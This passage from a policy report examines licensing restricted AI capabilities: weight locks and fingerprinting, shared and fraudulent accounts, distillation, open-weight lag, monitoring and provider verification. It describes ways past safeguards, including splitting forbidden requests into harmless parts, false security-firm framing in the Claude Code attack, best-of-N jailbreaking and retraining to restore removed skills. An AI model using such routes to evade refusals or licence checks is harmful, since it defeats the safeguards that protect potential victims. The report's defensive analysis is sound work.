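Clifford and colleagues state that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get round them. The assumption about hardware is a larger problem for capability licensing, because the licence holder has the authorised device. A dishonest holder could read the fingerprint, unscramble the weights and share them. A hard lock is more useful against a thief who copies the file from the holder's disk but has no access to the machine.

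### OML and permission for every request

Cheng and colleagues tried to define what a good lock on distributed weights must do. They call the goal OML, for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download the model and run it locally, the owner could charge for each use, and the model would work properly only with the owner's permission.

In the ideal version, a user with a prompt x sends the owner h(x), a code calculated from x. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key to turn h(x) into a permission that works only for that prompt. The model's answer should be almost the same as the original model's with the permission, and much worse without it.

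If h(x) hides the prompt, dual-use capabilities are harder to license, because the owner can charge for a request but can't tell whether the user wants a recipe or an exploit. The owner would have to either see the prompt, which gives up the privacy of running the model locally, or rely on the model to identify which capability the request needs.

Cheng and colleagues define security in two ways, both as games. In each game, the attacker has the complete protected model, including its weights, and can obtain permissions and answers for N prompts.

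- Model extraction resistance: the attacker builds a separate model that needs no permission. The referee then picks a new prompt, and the attacker wins if the separate model's answer is close enough to the original's.
- Permission forgery resistance: the referee picks a new prompt, and the attacker has to produce a permission for it. The attacker wins if the protected model then gives an answer close enough to the original's.

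A scheme meets a definition if every attacker with a given amount of computing time has only a small chance of winning. The simple design with a deletable check shows why both definitions are necessary. If its signatures are sound, nobody can forge a permission, so it meets the second definition. It fails the first completely because deleting the check produces an unrestricted model.

They prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the attacker can eventually learn everything the model does from those answers. They also prove that a scheme meeting both definitions exists if a powerful kind of program obfuscation exists for the model and nobody can forge the permissions.

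The last result puts a limit on how many answers an owner can safely authorise. Under simplifying assumptions, an attacker can learn a close copy of the model after about

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

authorised answers. Here d measures how complex the model is, ε is the error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance that the attempt fails, and C is a constant. An attacker who wants half the error therefore needs about four times as many answers. The formula says little about a particular language model, since nobody knows its d with any precision. It also concerns a copy of the whole model, and an attacker who wants one skill and starts from another capable model may need far fewer answers.

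### Catching unlicensed use afterwards

OML 1.0, the first working construction, detects unlicensed use after it happens instead of blocking it in advance. The owner fine-tunes the model to give secret, unusual answers to a set of secret questions. Cheng and colleagues call these question-and-answer pairs fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, puts up a deposit and promises to report every use. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the hosted model gives a secret answer and there is no record of permission for that request, the host loses its deposit.

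If a host fails to report a share α of its requests, its chance of passing n independent checks undetected is (1 − α)^n. A host that hides 5% of requests would have about a 5% chance of passing 60 checks and less than a 1% chance of passing 90. These figures hold only if the host can't recognise the inspectors' questions.

Cheng and colleagues added roughly 1,000 fingerprints to a model of about 7 billion weights with little loss of accuracy. In models with up to 2,000 fingerprints, around half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. Cheng's slides on *OML* report that later work added 24,576 fingerprints to a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

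The slides also describe weaknesses. Inspectors can query only public services, so they can't detect private use. A host has the weights, which the owner can't take back, and may learn to spot the fingerprints, for example from how little the secret answers vary.

These weaknesses are tolerable for a premium feature. A hosting company has a deposit to lose and needs public customers, so the scheme could recover much of the revenue. It offers almost no protection against someone who downloads the weights to design a pathogen in private, and no deposit would compensate for the damage. Cheng likewise writes that in high-risk uses "harm cannot be monetized", and considers advance permission necessary for them.

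### Obfuscation and computing on encrypted data

With ordinary software obfuscation, a developer can try to make the licence check hard to find by spreading it through the model's calculations, rearranging the code and adding misleading instructions. This hardly slows the model down, but it has no proof of security, and one skilled person who removes the check can publish the unlocked model for everyone.

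Indistinguishability obfuscation is the stronger kind that the theorem assumes. It transforms programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one produced the transformed version. It could bind a licence check to a model so closely that an attacker couldn't separate them. Cryptographers published a construction based on well-studied assumptions in 2021, but it is far from practical for a program with billions of weights. Cheng and colleagues treat it as an ideal for practical methods to imitate.

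Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The provider could publish encrypted weights, and a customer could run the model and get an encrypted answer. Only the provider could decrypt that answer, and it would do so only for licence holders. The security depends on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer.

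Cheng and colleagues estimate that the technique takes 1,000 to 100,000 times the normal amount of computation. An answer that usually takes ten seconds would take about three hours to twelve days. Some schemes also work only with whole numbers, so the provider would have to round the weights and might lose accuracy. Even a much faster version would be awkward for licensing, because the customer would do all the computing and still need the provider to unlock every answer. Unless the design also hid the answers from the provider, the customer might as well use the provider's server.

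A provider can reduce overhead by protecting only a small, essential part of the model with an enclave or encryption and obfuscating the rest. Cheng and colleagues call this a melange. A smaller protected part adds less overhead but may be easier for an attacker to replace by retraining. They proposed the melange partly because GPUs with enclaves were not yet commercially available for large models. Now that Nvidia sells them, a provider has less reason to leave most of the model outside the enclave.

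### Releasing weights without the restricted capability

A provider can also publish weights that have nothing to unlock. It can train the model on filtered data, or remove a GRAM module or REX's extra experts before release. Users can then inspect the model, adapt it and run it offline without a licence. An attacker gains nothing by deleting a check or stealing a key.

The protection depends entirely on how thoroughly the developer removed the capability. Somebody with the weights can retrain them for months, on far more material than the simulated attacker in the GRAM tests had. A provider therefore has to test the model against serious retraining attacks before release. If the provider later finds that the capability is easy to restore, it can publish a better version, but people can keep using the old one.

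Leaving the capability out also means that a licence alone can't restore it. If a vetted virologist with a valid licence downloaded the public model, the weights would still lack the virology capability. The provider would have to supply it.

The provider could send the virologist the module as an ordinary file to attach to the public weights. But the virologist could pass the file on, as could anyone who received it, and the provider could not withdraw it. If the provider instead encrypted the module for an enclave, the core would have to run there too, because a GRAM module works together with the core in every layer. The virologist would then have to use the core that the provider approved, though a module might not work well with a retrained core anyway.

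The safer choice is to keep the full model on the provider's server. The virologist could use the public copy for most work and send only virology questions to the server, where the provider can check the licence, filter the answers and withdraw access. But those may be the questions the laboratory wanted to keep on its own machines. A provider that only filtered its training data has no module in reserve, so it must train an adapter or another model before it can offer the capability to anyone.

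## Shared credentials, divided tasks and substitute models

Keeping the model on the provider's server stops people from removing the lock, but many attackers don't need to remove it. A stronger lock helps little against most of their other options, which include using somebody else's account, obtaining a licence under false pretences, misusing a genuine licence, dividing a forbidden task into permitted parts, and switching to a model that needs no licence.

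### Borrowed, resold and stolen accounts

A shared login defeats authentication because the server finds a valid licence and answers someone the issuer did not vet. Theft is easier to prevent than lending or resale, because the victim of a theft wants to stop it. A physical security key blocks most remote thieves, but a holder who wants to share access can log in with the key and submit other people's requests.

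NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a trade in access to American models. Proxy services known as transfer stations relay customers' requests to get around the AI companies' geographic restrictions. The agencies also accuse Chinese AI companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. CyberInsider lists pools of accounts among the methods. This is evidence of a market in ordinary accounts. A licensed account would presumably sell for a higher price, but its seller would take a bigger risk because the issuer has the holder's verified name.

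Short-lived keys and approved network addresses make a credential harder to share. The agencies recommend that providers also look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and accounts with as much traffic as a whole company. These checks will also flag some honest licence holders. For example, a penetration tester who leaves an agent running all night soon after getting a licence looks much like a reseller with a new customer.

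### Why broad tiers open less

Suppose each licensed account has a 0.5% chance per year of being compromised. With n accounts, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − 0.995^n, and the expected number of compromises is 0.005 × n.

| Licensed accounts | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Expected compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (one full Red Team Access group) | 31% | 0.4 |
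| 300 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 25 |

With 5,000 accounts, the issuer should expect a compromise about every two weeks. If each one takes 30 days to notice, an average of about two accounts are compromised at any given time. With 300 accounts, at least one is compromised only about 12% of the time.

To get the larger group down to 1.5 expected compromises, the issuer would have to cut the yearly risk per account from 0.5% to 0.03%. That is hard while admitting more people, many of them without a security department. Limiting what each account can access is easier, as Anthropic does by keeping exploit development out of its broadest tier.

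The 0.5% is invented, and the formula for the chance of at least one compromise assumes that accounts fail independently. But a thief who breaks into one firm's login system might get all 75 of its accounts at once. The expected number of compromised accounts would stay the same, but the compromises would come in clusters.

### False applicants

A false identity or a shell company defeats the issuer's vetting. Every later check then works correctly for the wrong person.

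The best-documented cases of this kind of fraud come from hiring. In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced that North Korean workers had used stolen and fake identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Accomplices had set up front companies and websites to make the workers look genuine. An employer usually learns more about a job applicant than an AI company learns about a license applicant, so an issuer should expect similar attempts to succeed sometimes. Hiring fraud also directly threatens licensing, because administrators at licensed firms give their own staff access. Somebody hired under a stolen name could therefore receive access without dealing with the issuer.

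Wybitul estimates that basic identity checks cost under $2 per user. But if someone uses a stolen identity, the records lead investigators to the victim. Interviews and calls to past clients would be harder to fake, but they take staff time and slow every application. An issuer could also give new license holders narrow access and widen it as they build a record, but this would delay honest newcomers too.

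### Holders who misuse their access

A genuine holder can misuse a licence without defeating any technical part of the scheme. The credential is theirs and the facts found in vetting were correct, but the issuer wrongly predicted how they would use the licence.

The closest public case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 50 organisations. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group on the chat service Discord had been using the model continuously since its release. The group used the access of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. According to Tom's Hardware, the contractor then gave colleagues access to the model. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report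 of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

This was insider misuse and sharing. It was apparently also a failure of authorisation, since knowing where a model is should not be enough to use it. It also shows the limits of vetting only customers, because Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully but the access came through a supplier.

An issuer can respond by monitoring use, limiting a licence to named systems and dates, or requiring a second person to approve the most dangerous work. Monitoring reduces privacy, although *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention. Limiting a licence to named systems and dates suits a contracted test better than open-ended research, and a researcher who works alone has no second person to approve the work.

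### Tasks divided into harmless parts

Dividing a task into separate questions defeats the step that identifies which capability a request needs. In Wybitul's example, a filter would refuse to explain how to modify a virus so that it avoids the immune system, but would probably explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, because that is ordinary immunology. Someone who knows which questions to ask could assemble the forbidden answer from many permitted ones.

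In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers gave the agent small technical tasks without the wider context and told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Both tricks work best when a provider can judge a request only by what the user says.

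Wybitul proposes requiring a licence for the harmless-looking parts of a divided task as well, so that an attacker would need a genuine credential instead of clever wording. Students and curious members of the public would also face extra checks.

A divided task also takes more requests, which gives the provider more chances to notice it. Suppose a task has ten parts and the filter flags each one 20% of the time. All ten pass unnoticed in only 11% of attempts (0.8^10). The extra chances don't help much if the filter just refuses the flagged part, because the attacker can reword it and carry on. They help far more if the provider counts flags and reviews accounts that collect several. But at a false-flag rate of 0.5%, an honest agent that makes 1,000 requests will collect about five flags, so the provider can't treat one or two as proof of misuse.

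An attacker can avoid the count by splitting a task across several accounts or companies. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare suspicious activity, which would make this easier to spot. But a company might then pass details of a license holder's sensitive work to others.

### Distillation

A developer can copy some of a model's ability by distillation, which means collecting the model's answers to a large number of prompts and training their own model to produce similar ones. The copy runs outside the licensing scheme, so cancelling the account used to collect the answers has no effect on it.

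In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to the scale of the extraction and to the companies' evasion of access rules.

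China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against the companies. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the specific reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

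The commerce ministry mostly defended the technique, and its reported remarks did not address the proxies or the shared subscriptions. The agencies' account has at least one error in its dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September. The details about DeepSeek therefore need some caution, though the error doesn't refute the rest of the account.

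The abilities that the agencies list are mainly reasoning, coding, legal work and tool use, and do not include exploit development or virology. A model learns directly only from the answers it receives, so a filter that withholds exploits from ordinary users also keeps them out of the copied data. This protection is incomplete because exploit writing depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can copy from the unrestricted answers. A few answers from a licensed account might then undo much of this protection. Greenblatt and colleagues found that one good example was often enough to recover most of a hidden ability, and a strong copied model might already have such an ability.

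The agencies recommend, among other defences, subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make copying less worthwhile. In a licensing scheme, this could harm honest licence holders more than a refusal would, because a defender might install a slightly faulty patch instead of looking for help elsewhere.

### How long a licence keeps a capability scarce

Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it entirely outside the licensing scheme. Licensing therefore limits access to a capability only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

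*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured how long open models take to match closed ones in cybersecurity. It tested models on 70 tasks that each required a particular skill, and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. One network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

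Other measurements are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a combined index of cybersecurity tests from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score.

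| Measurement | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, single cybersecurity skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, length of task | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when Moonshot published the weights |
| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days when Amazon published the weights |

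The most direct evidence about a licensed capability came on 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open model had matched the restricted one on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close to succeeding. Neither completed the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had done so. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and the networks had no human defenders.

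Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so this level of ability stayed restricted for 148 days, or nearly five months. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the period is about seven months, counted from Preview's first restricted release in April. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of how long the abilities covered by a cybersecurity licence issued now will stay restricted. A two-week review would take up roughly a tenth of that period, and a two-month wait for approval could take up to half.

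The estimated gap of four to seven months could change quickly because it is an average over a few models. It also applies only to cybersecurity, and AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities. A virology licence might therefore keep virology capabilities scarce for much longer, or for hardly any time.

Licence holders can also move to a newer restricted model before open models catch up with the old one. The licence then keeps them several months ahead for as long as the gap between restricted and open models lasts, even though no particular level of ability stays restricted. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the best current closed models in 2027.

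### Whether the delay is worth the burden

One objection to licensing is that it burdens only honest people. A criminal can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did not refuse any of AISI's cybersecurity tasks. An honest tester has to hand over a passport, wait for a decision and accept monitoring. This objection is largely right for any capability that open models already match.

An attacker who uses an open model does not have to pay more for each attempt. In July, AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. By December, according to Martin, each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. The attacker does have to wait for an open model to be released and usually has to accept less ability than the newest restricted models offer. Licensing probably hinders attackers more when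 they need the newest model and have to buy, steal or fraudulently obtain an account.

The reply to the objection is that defenders can use the delay to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable tool. This is why AISI calls the delay a preparation time, and Anthropic organised Project Glasswing around the same idea. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly fixes reach users. If a fix takes two months to arrive, a five-month delay protects users only from the flaws that defenders fix in the first three months. Equipment that is updated once a year may get almost no protection.

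Fixes can also help attackers. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders who find more flaws with a licensed model will publish more fixes, and attackers with an older open model can learn from them. To benefit from the delay, software makers therefore have to distribute fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

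There is some evidence that defenders are doing extra work, but none that licensing is the cause. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a surge of critical flaws in October 2026, Lambert (2026) thought that more people and money were going into repairs out of public view. Lambert took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working, and expected the number of discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before leveling off.

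The case for a licence is therefore good when a capability is new, but it weakens as open models approach that capability. Issuers should compare each restricted capability with the best open model every few months and loosen the requirements once the open model can do the same work. OpenAI's Blue tier, which reduces refusals only on older models, already follows a similar pattern. A provider might still keep some checks after an open model has caught up, since a beginner may find it easier to misuse a familiar chatbot than to install a large model. That reason no longer applies once another company offers the open model through an equally simple website.

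## Checking that users and providers keep to the terms

While a capability is still scarce, licensing it protects people only if licence holders use it for the work they declared and the provider's restrictions keep everyone else from using it. Providers check on licence holders by storing and reviewing their requests. Outsiders have less evidence for checking on a provider, because the model, the filter and the licence records are all on the provider's machines.

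### Keeping and reviewing requests

A filter checks each request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only when somebody compares many requests. One example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps making small changes to a forbidden request until one version gets through. The attack is recognizable when three hundred variations come from one account, even though any one of them may look like a clumsy question.

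Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts to and answers from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days. By default, no employee can read them. Automated systems scan the stored text, and a small group of approved reviewers can open anything the systems flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement, according to its *API and data retention*.

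A patient attacker can exploit the time limit on stored questions. If somebody asks one suspicious question every five weeks, and none is flagged on its own, Anthropic never holds two of them at once. With a longer limit, Anthropic would catch more of these attackers but would also hold more sensitive text that a hacker could steal.

Unless they already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, members of the Cyber Verification Program have to accept data retention on every model in the programme, including the Opus and Sonnet models that other customers can use without it. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the 30-day retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company called the rule a real risk to its business, but essential for catching "sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".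 Anthropic's claim that the rule is essential deserves some weight, because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate the need for a rule that may drive customers away.

### The confidentiality objection

Some customers can't let a provider log their requests. A bank's prompts may contain information that the law lets only certain people see, and a testing firm's contracts may forbid it from sharing clients' details. Monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use.

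Both companies have responded with systems that leave the logs in storage the customer controls. Anthropic developed its version with more than 100 customers, including large American banks, and describes it in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins. They send any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic's API documentation already lists this arrangement for eligible organisations, although the Cyber Verification Program's guidance still describes it as awaiting general release. Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so it presumably went without the long-term monitoring it considers essential.

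OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). Automated systems again look for patterns across requests, but OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert, which it can act on without seeing the text. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI to appeal.

If a rogue employee or a thief is misusing a bank's account, the bank wants to know and will probably act on Anthropic's flag. If the firm itself is dishonest, it can ignore the flag, and it is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether Anthropic would find out. A dishonest firm can't hide OpenAI's signal this way. But a category and a severity are of little use for judging a licensed tester, whose ordinary work is developing exploits. OpenAI would need the text, or at least the target, to tell a permitted test from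 an attack.

Neither system fully answers the objection, because the provider's software still reads the prompts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that users deserve to know where a company stores their data, how long it keeps them and what it does with them. Customer-controlled storage settles where the data are stored and gives the customer more say over how long they are kept. To know what the provider does with the data, the customer still relies largely on the provider's description of its own software.

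### Uses the provider cannot see

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero retention, especially for customers who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose. The current rules are more specific. A Daybreak licence does not include zero retention, and OpenAI tells customers who have zero retention on a GPT‑6 Cyber project to also set up Private Safety Processing. This makes monitoring a condition of using the strongest specialised model.

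Anthropic has a similar problem with Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models. The Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated flags by default, and Bedrock doesn't yet support it. For now, Anthropic accepts only Bedrock customers that have an exemption from data retention, because it has already agreed to do without the review for them. This means the program admits the Bedrock customers that Anthropic can monitor least.

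AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon keeps Fable prompts and answers on Bedrock for up to 30 days and may have people review them, without passing them to Anthropic. If a customer's settings forbid this, Bedrock blocks the request, so it checks consent to monitoring automatically, as it might check a licence. This review doesn't apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet but not Fable. On Google's Agent Platform, members of the program must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

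### Narrowing and withdrawing a licence

When a review finds misuse, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the holder's licence at its sole discretion. OpenAI's terms are broader and let it suspend or end access without a refund, add conditions, or demand more documents before the customer can continue. These terms appear in English in *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of OpenAI's application form.

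The same terms make the customer do some of the checking. It must tell OpenAI if its answers on the form stop being accurate, and report any suspected misuse immediately. It is responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials and must cover OpenAI's costs if misuse of those credentials leads to a third-party claim. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. These terms give an established company good reason to supervise its staff, but hardly affect a shell company with no assets.

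Discretion to suspend access lets a provider act before an attack is complete, when the evidence is still uncertain. But the provider can also suspend honest licence holders by mistake, because penetration tests and real intrusions produce similar logs. The participant terms set no standard of evidence and no deadline for restoring access after a mistaken suspension, so a testing firm could lose its main tool halfway through a contract. Narrowing the licence first, for example by blocking exploit development but still allowing defensive work, would do less damage than withdrawing it completely, though neither step can recover an exploit the holder has already copied.

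### Proof that the target's owner agreed

Even a complete log rarely shows whether the target's owner consented to a penetration test, which determines whether the test is legal. The log contains the license holder's requests and perhaps the target's address, but the owner's consent is usually in a contract that the provider has never seen. In OpenAI's published demonstration of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the user identified the live target only by a placeholder domain name, and the prompt would contain no evidence of permission even with a real address.

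Consent matters mainly for live systems. A researcher who studies a copy of open-source software on their own computer doesn't need an owner's permission, so a provider that demanded proof of consent for every exploit would obstruct a lot of legitimate work.

AWS already asks for technical proof in its own testing product, AWS Security Agent. According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, the agent tests only domains that the customer has verified. The customer can do this in three ways:

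- add a code from AWS to the domain's DNS records, the public entries that direct traffic to it
- put a file containing a code at a set address on the web server
- for a private network, show that the name leads to a private address.

The first two methods also cover subdomains, so verifying example.com allows tests of billing.example.com. Customers who have permission but can't complete the check can ask AWS for a manual review and explain why they are authorised.

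This is much better evidence than a promise, but it proves only that the user controls the domain, not that they are authorized to attack it. An intruder who has broken into a web server could put the file there. A company's subdomain may also lead to a shop or help desk that another firm runs, and that firm may not have agreed to a test.

A provider could combine the domain check with a signed statement from the client. It might work like this:

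1. The client signs a statement that names the testing firm, the systems and the dates.
2. The client proves control of each system, for example with a DNS record.
3. The provider attaches the list of systems and dates to the firm's licensed workspace.
4. The provider's software lets the model's agent connect only to those systems, and only until the end date.

For a bug bounty, the provider could instead check the target against the scope that the company has published, with no new paperwork.

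The fourth step works only when the provider controls the agent's network connections, as AWS does when its own agent runs the test. If the model only writes an exploit, the tester can copy it to another computer and use it against any target. The scheme would also reveal the tester's clients to the AI company. A trusted intermediary could check the statement and pass on only the list of permitted addresses, though an address often identifies its owner.

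### Testing a lock from outside

The provider can also make mistakes or exaggerate. Most published results about locks come from the company or researchers who built them. To check a licensing scheme, an outside tester would need several things that an ordinary customer lacks.

Testers would need accounts at every tier, including one licensed for the wrong subject, because in earlier tests some permission-aware models refused users with no permission but answered users who held an unrelated one. In OpenAI's API, a tester with a Red licence could send the same prompt under standard, Blue and Red access by changing one field, so only the access level would vary. A separate unlicensed account would still be useful, in case the service treats licensed accounts differently even under standard access.

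The model and its filter must also stay the same throughout the test. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August without changing the model's name, so a test that ran from July to September would have mixed results from two versions of the filter. The provider could give the tester a frozen copy of the model and filter, or at least a version number for the filter.

The test questions should cover the locked capability, related subjects that should stay open, and ordinary work. The tester also needs an elicitation budget, which is a stated number of hours, requests and retraining attempts for trying to get past the lock. For instance, GRAM's resistance to half a million tokens of retraining is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker using fifty million.

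A refusal rate on its own can't replace these measurements. The invented figures below describe three services that all refuse 95% of exploit requests from unlicensed users:

| Measurement | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit requests refused, unlicensed user | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Exploit tasks completed after 50 rewordings, unlicensed user | 3% | 60% | 3% |
| Exploit tasks completed, licensed user | 62% | 62% | 4% |
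| Ordinary coding tasks completed, unlicensed user | 80% | 80% | 35% |

Only provider A effectively stops unlicensed users from getting exploits. Users can get past provider B's restriction if they keep trying. Provider C's model can hardly write exploits for anyone, so its restriction serves no purpose and gets in the way of ordinary programmers. To see these differences, the tester has to check whether each answer works instead of counting refusals.

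Even if all of a tester's n independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. Three hundred failures rule out a success rate above 1%, but not one of 0.5%, at which an attacker would get through about once in 200 attempts. These limits apply only to the methods the tester tried.

The outside tests of 2026 supply parts of this comparison. AISI, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan attacked Fable's filter as an unlicensed user would, and AISI later measured what Mythos 5 could do on simulated networks. Together the tests cover both unlicensed and licensed access, but they used different tasks, so they can't show how much a given licence adds. That would require running the same tasks at each tier.

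Identity checks make surprise inspections harder because the AI company knows who holds each licensed account. A dishonest company could apply its restrictions more strictly to known testers. A tester could ask ordinary licence holders to run some of the test questions, with the provider's advance consent so that those holders don't lose their access.

### Which model answered

A regulator checking a provider without visiting its data centre might want proof that a particular model answered, that a particular filter was running, and that the server checked a licence.

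Statistical tests can check the first claim cheaply. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used about ten answers per prompt and typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights. Such a test with 25 prompts needs 250 answers, which cost about 31 cents at 50 tokens each and an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.

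The method is weaker against a provider trying to hide something. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that it is hard to detect a slightly compressed model, or one that the provider substitutes for only some requests, with tests based only on text. For a closed model, the tester also has no trusted copy and can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. Confirming that the model matches also doesn't show whether the lock is in place. Fable and Mythos, for example, have the same weights, so they should pass as the same model on harmless questions.

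A tester who has the weights can run a stronger check. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The tester runs the same text through their own copy of the model and compares fingerprints, which is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. In the paper's experiments, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. Few AI companies would give an outsider the weights, so the tester would probably have to work inside the provider's security perimeter.

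Cryptographic proofs avoid that requirement. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the committed weights produced that answer from that prompt. These proofs are slow to make. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, each proof for a model a hundred times larger would take about a day. Researchers have since built faster systems, but even one a hundred times faster would need about 15 minutes per proof for a model that large. A provider could instead prove only a random sample of its answers, as long as it couldn't choose which ones.

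### Whether the filter ran and the licence was valid

A licence check is a small calculation, so proving it takes much less computation than proving a large model's answer. Proving a small filter that reads only text would also take fairly little. The provider could prove that the filter passed the text or that the user held a valid licence, and the user could confirm that the proof referred to the answer they received. Fable 5.1 would need more computation because its first-stage filter reads the large model's activations, so the proof would have to include the part of the model's computation that produced them.

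Attestation slows the system far less, by a few per cent on a well-configured machine. For each answer, the provider's hardware could sign a receipt that identifies the model, the filter and the licence check. This requires trusting the chip manufacturer, and trusting the provider not to tamper with its own hardware.

Some people have begun to write specifications for such receipts. *Agent Delegation Receipts (2026)* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that is not a standard. It proposes tying a user's signed permission to a measurement of the model, so that the system blocks the task if the operator later swaps in a different model. Even a legitimate update would need new permission.

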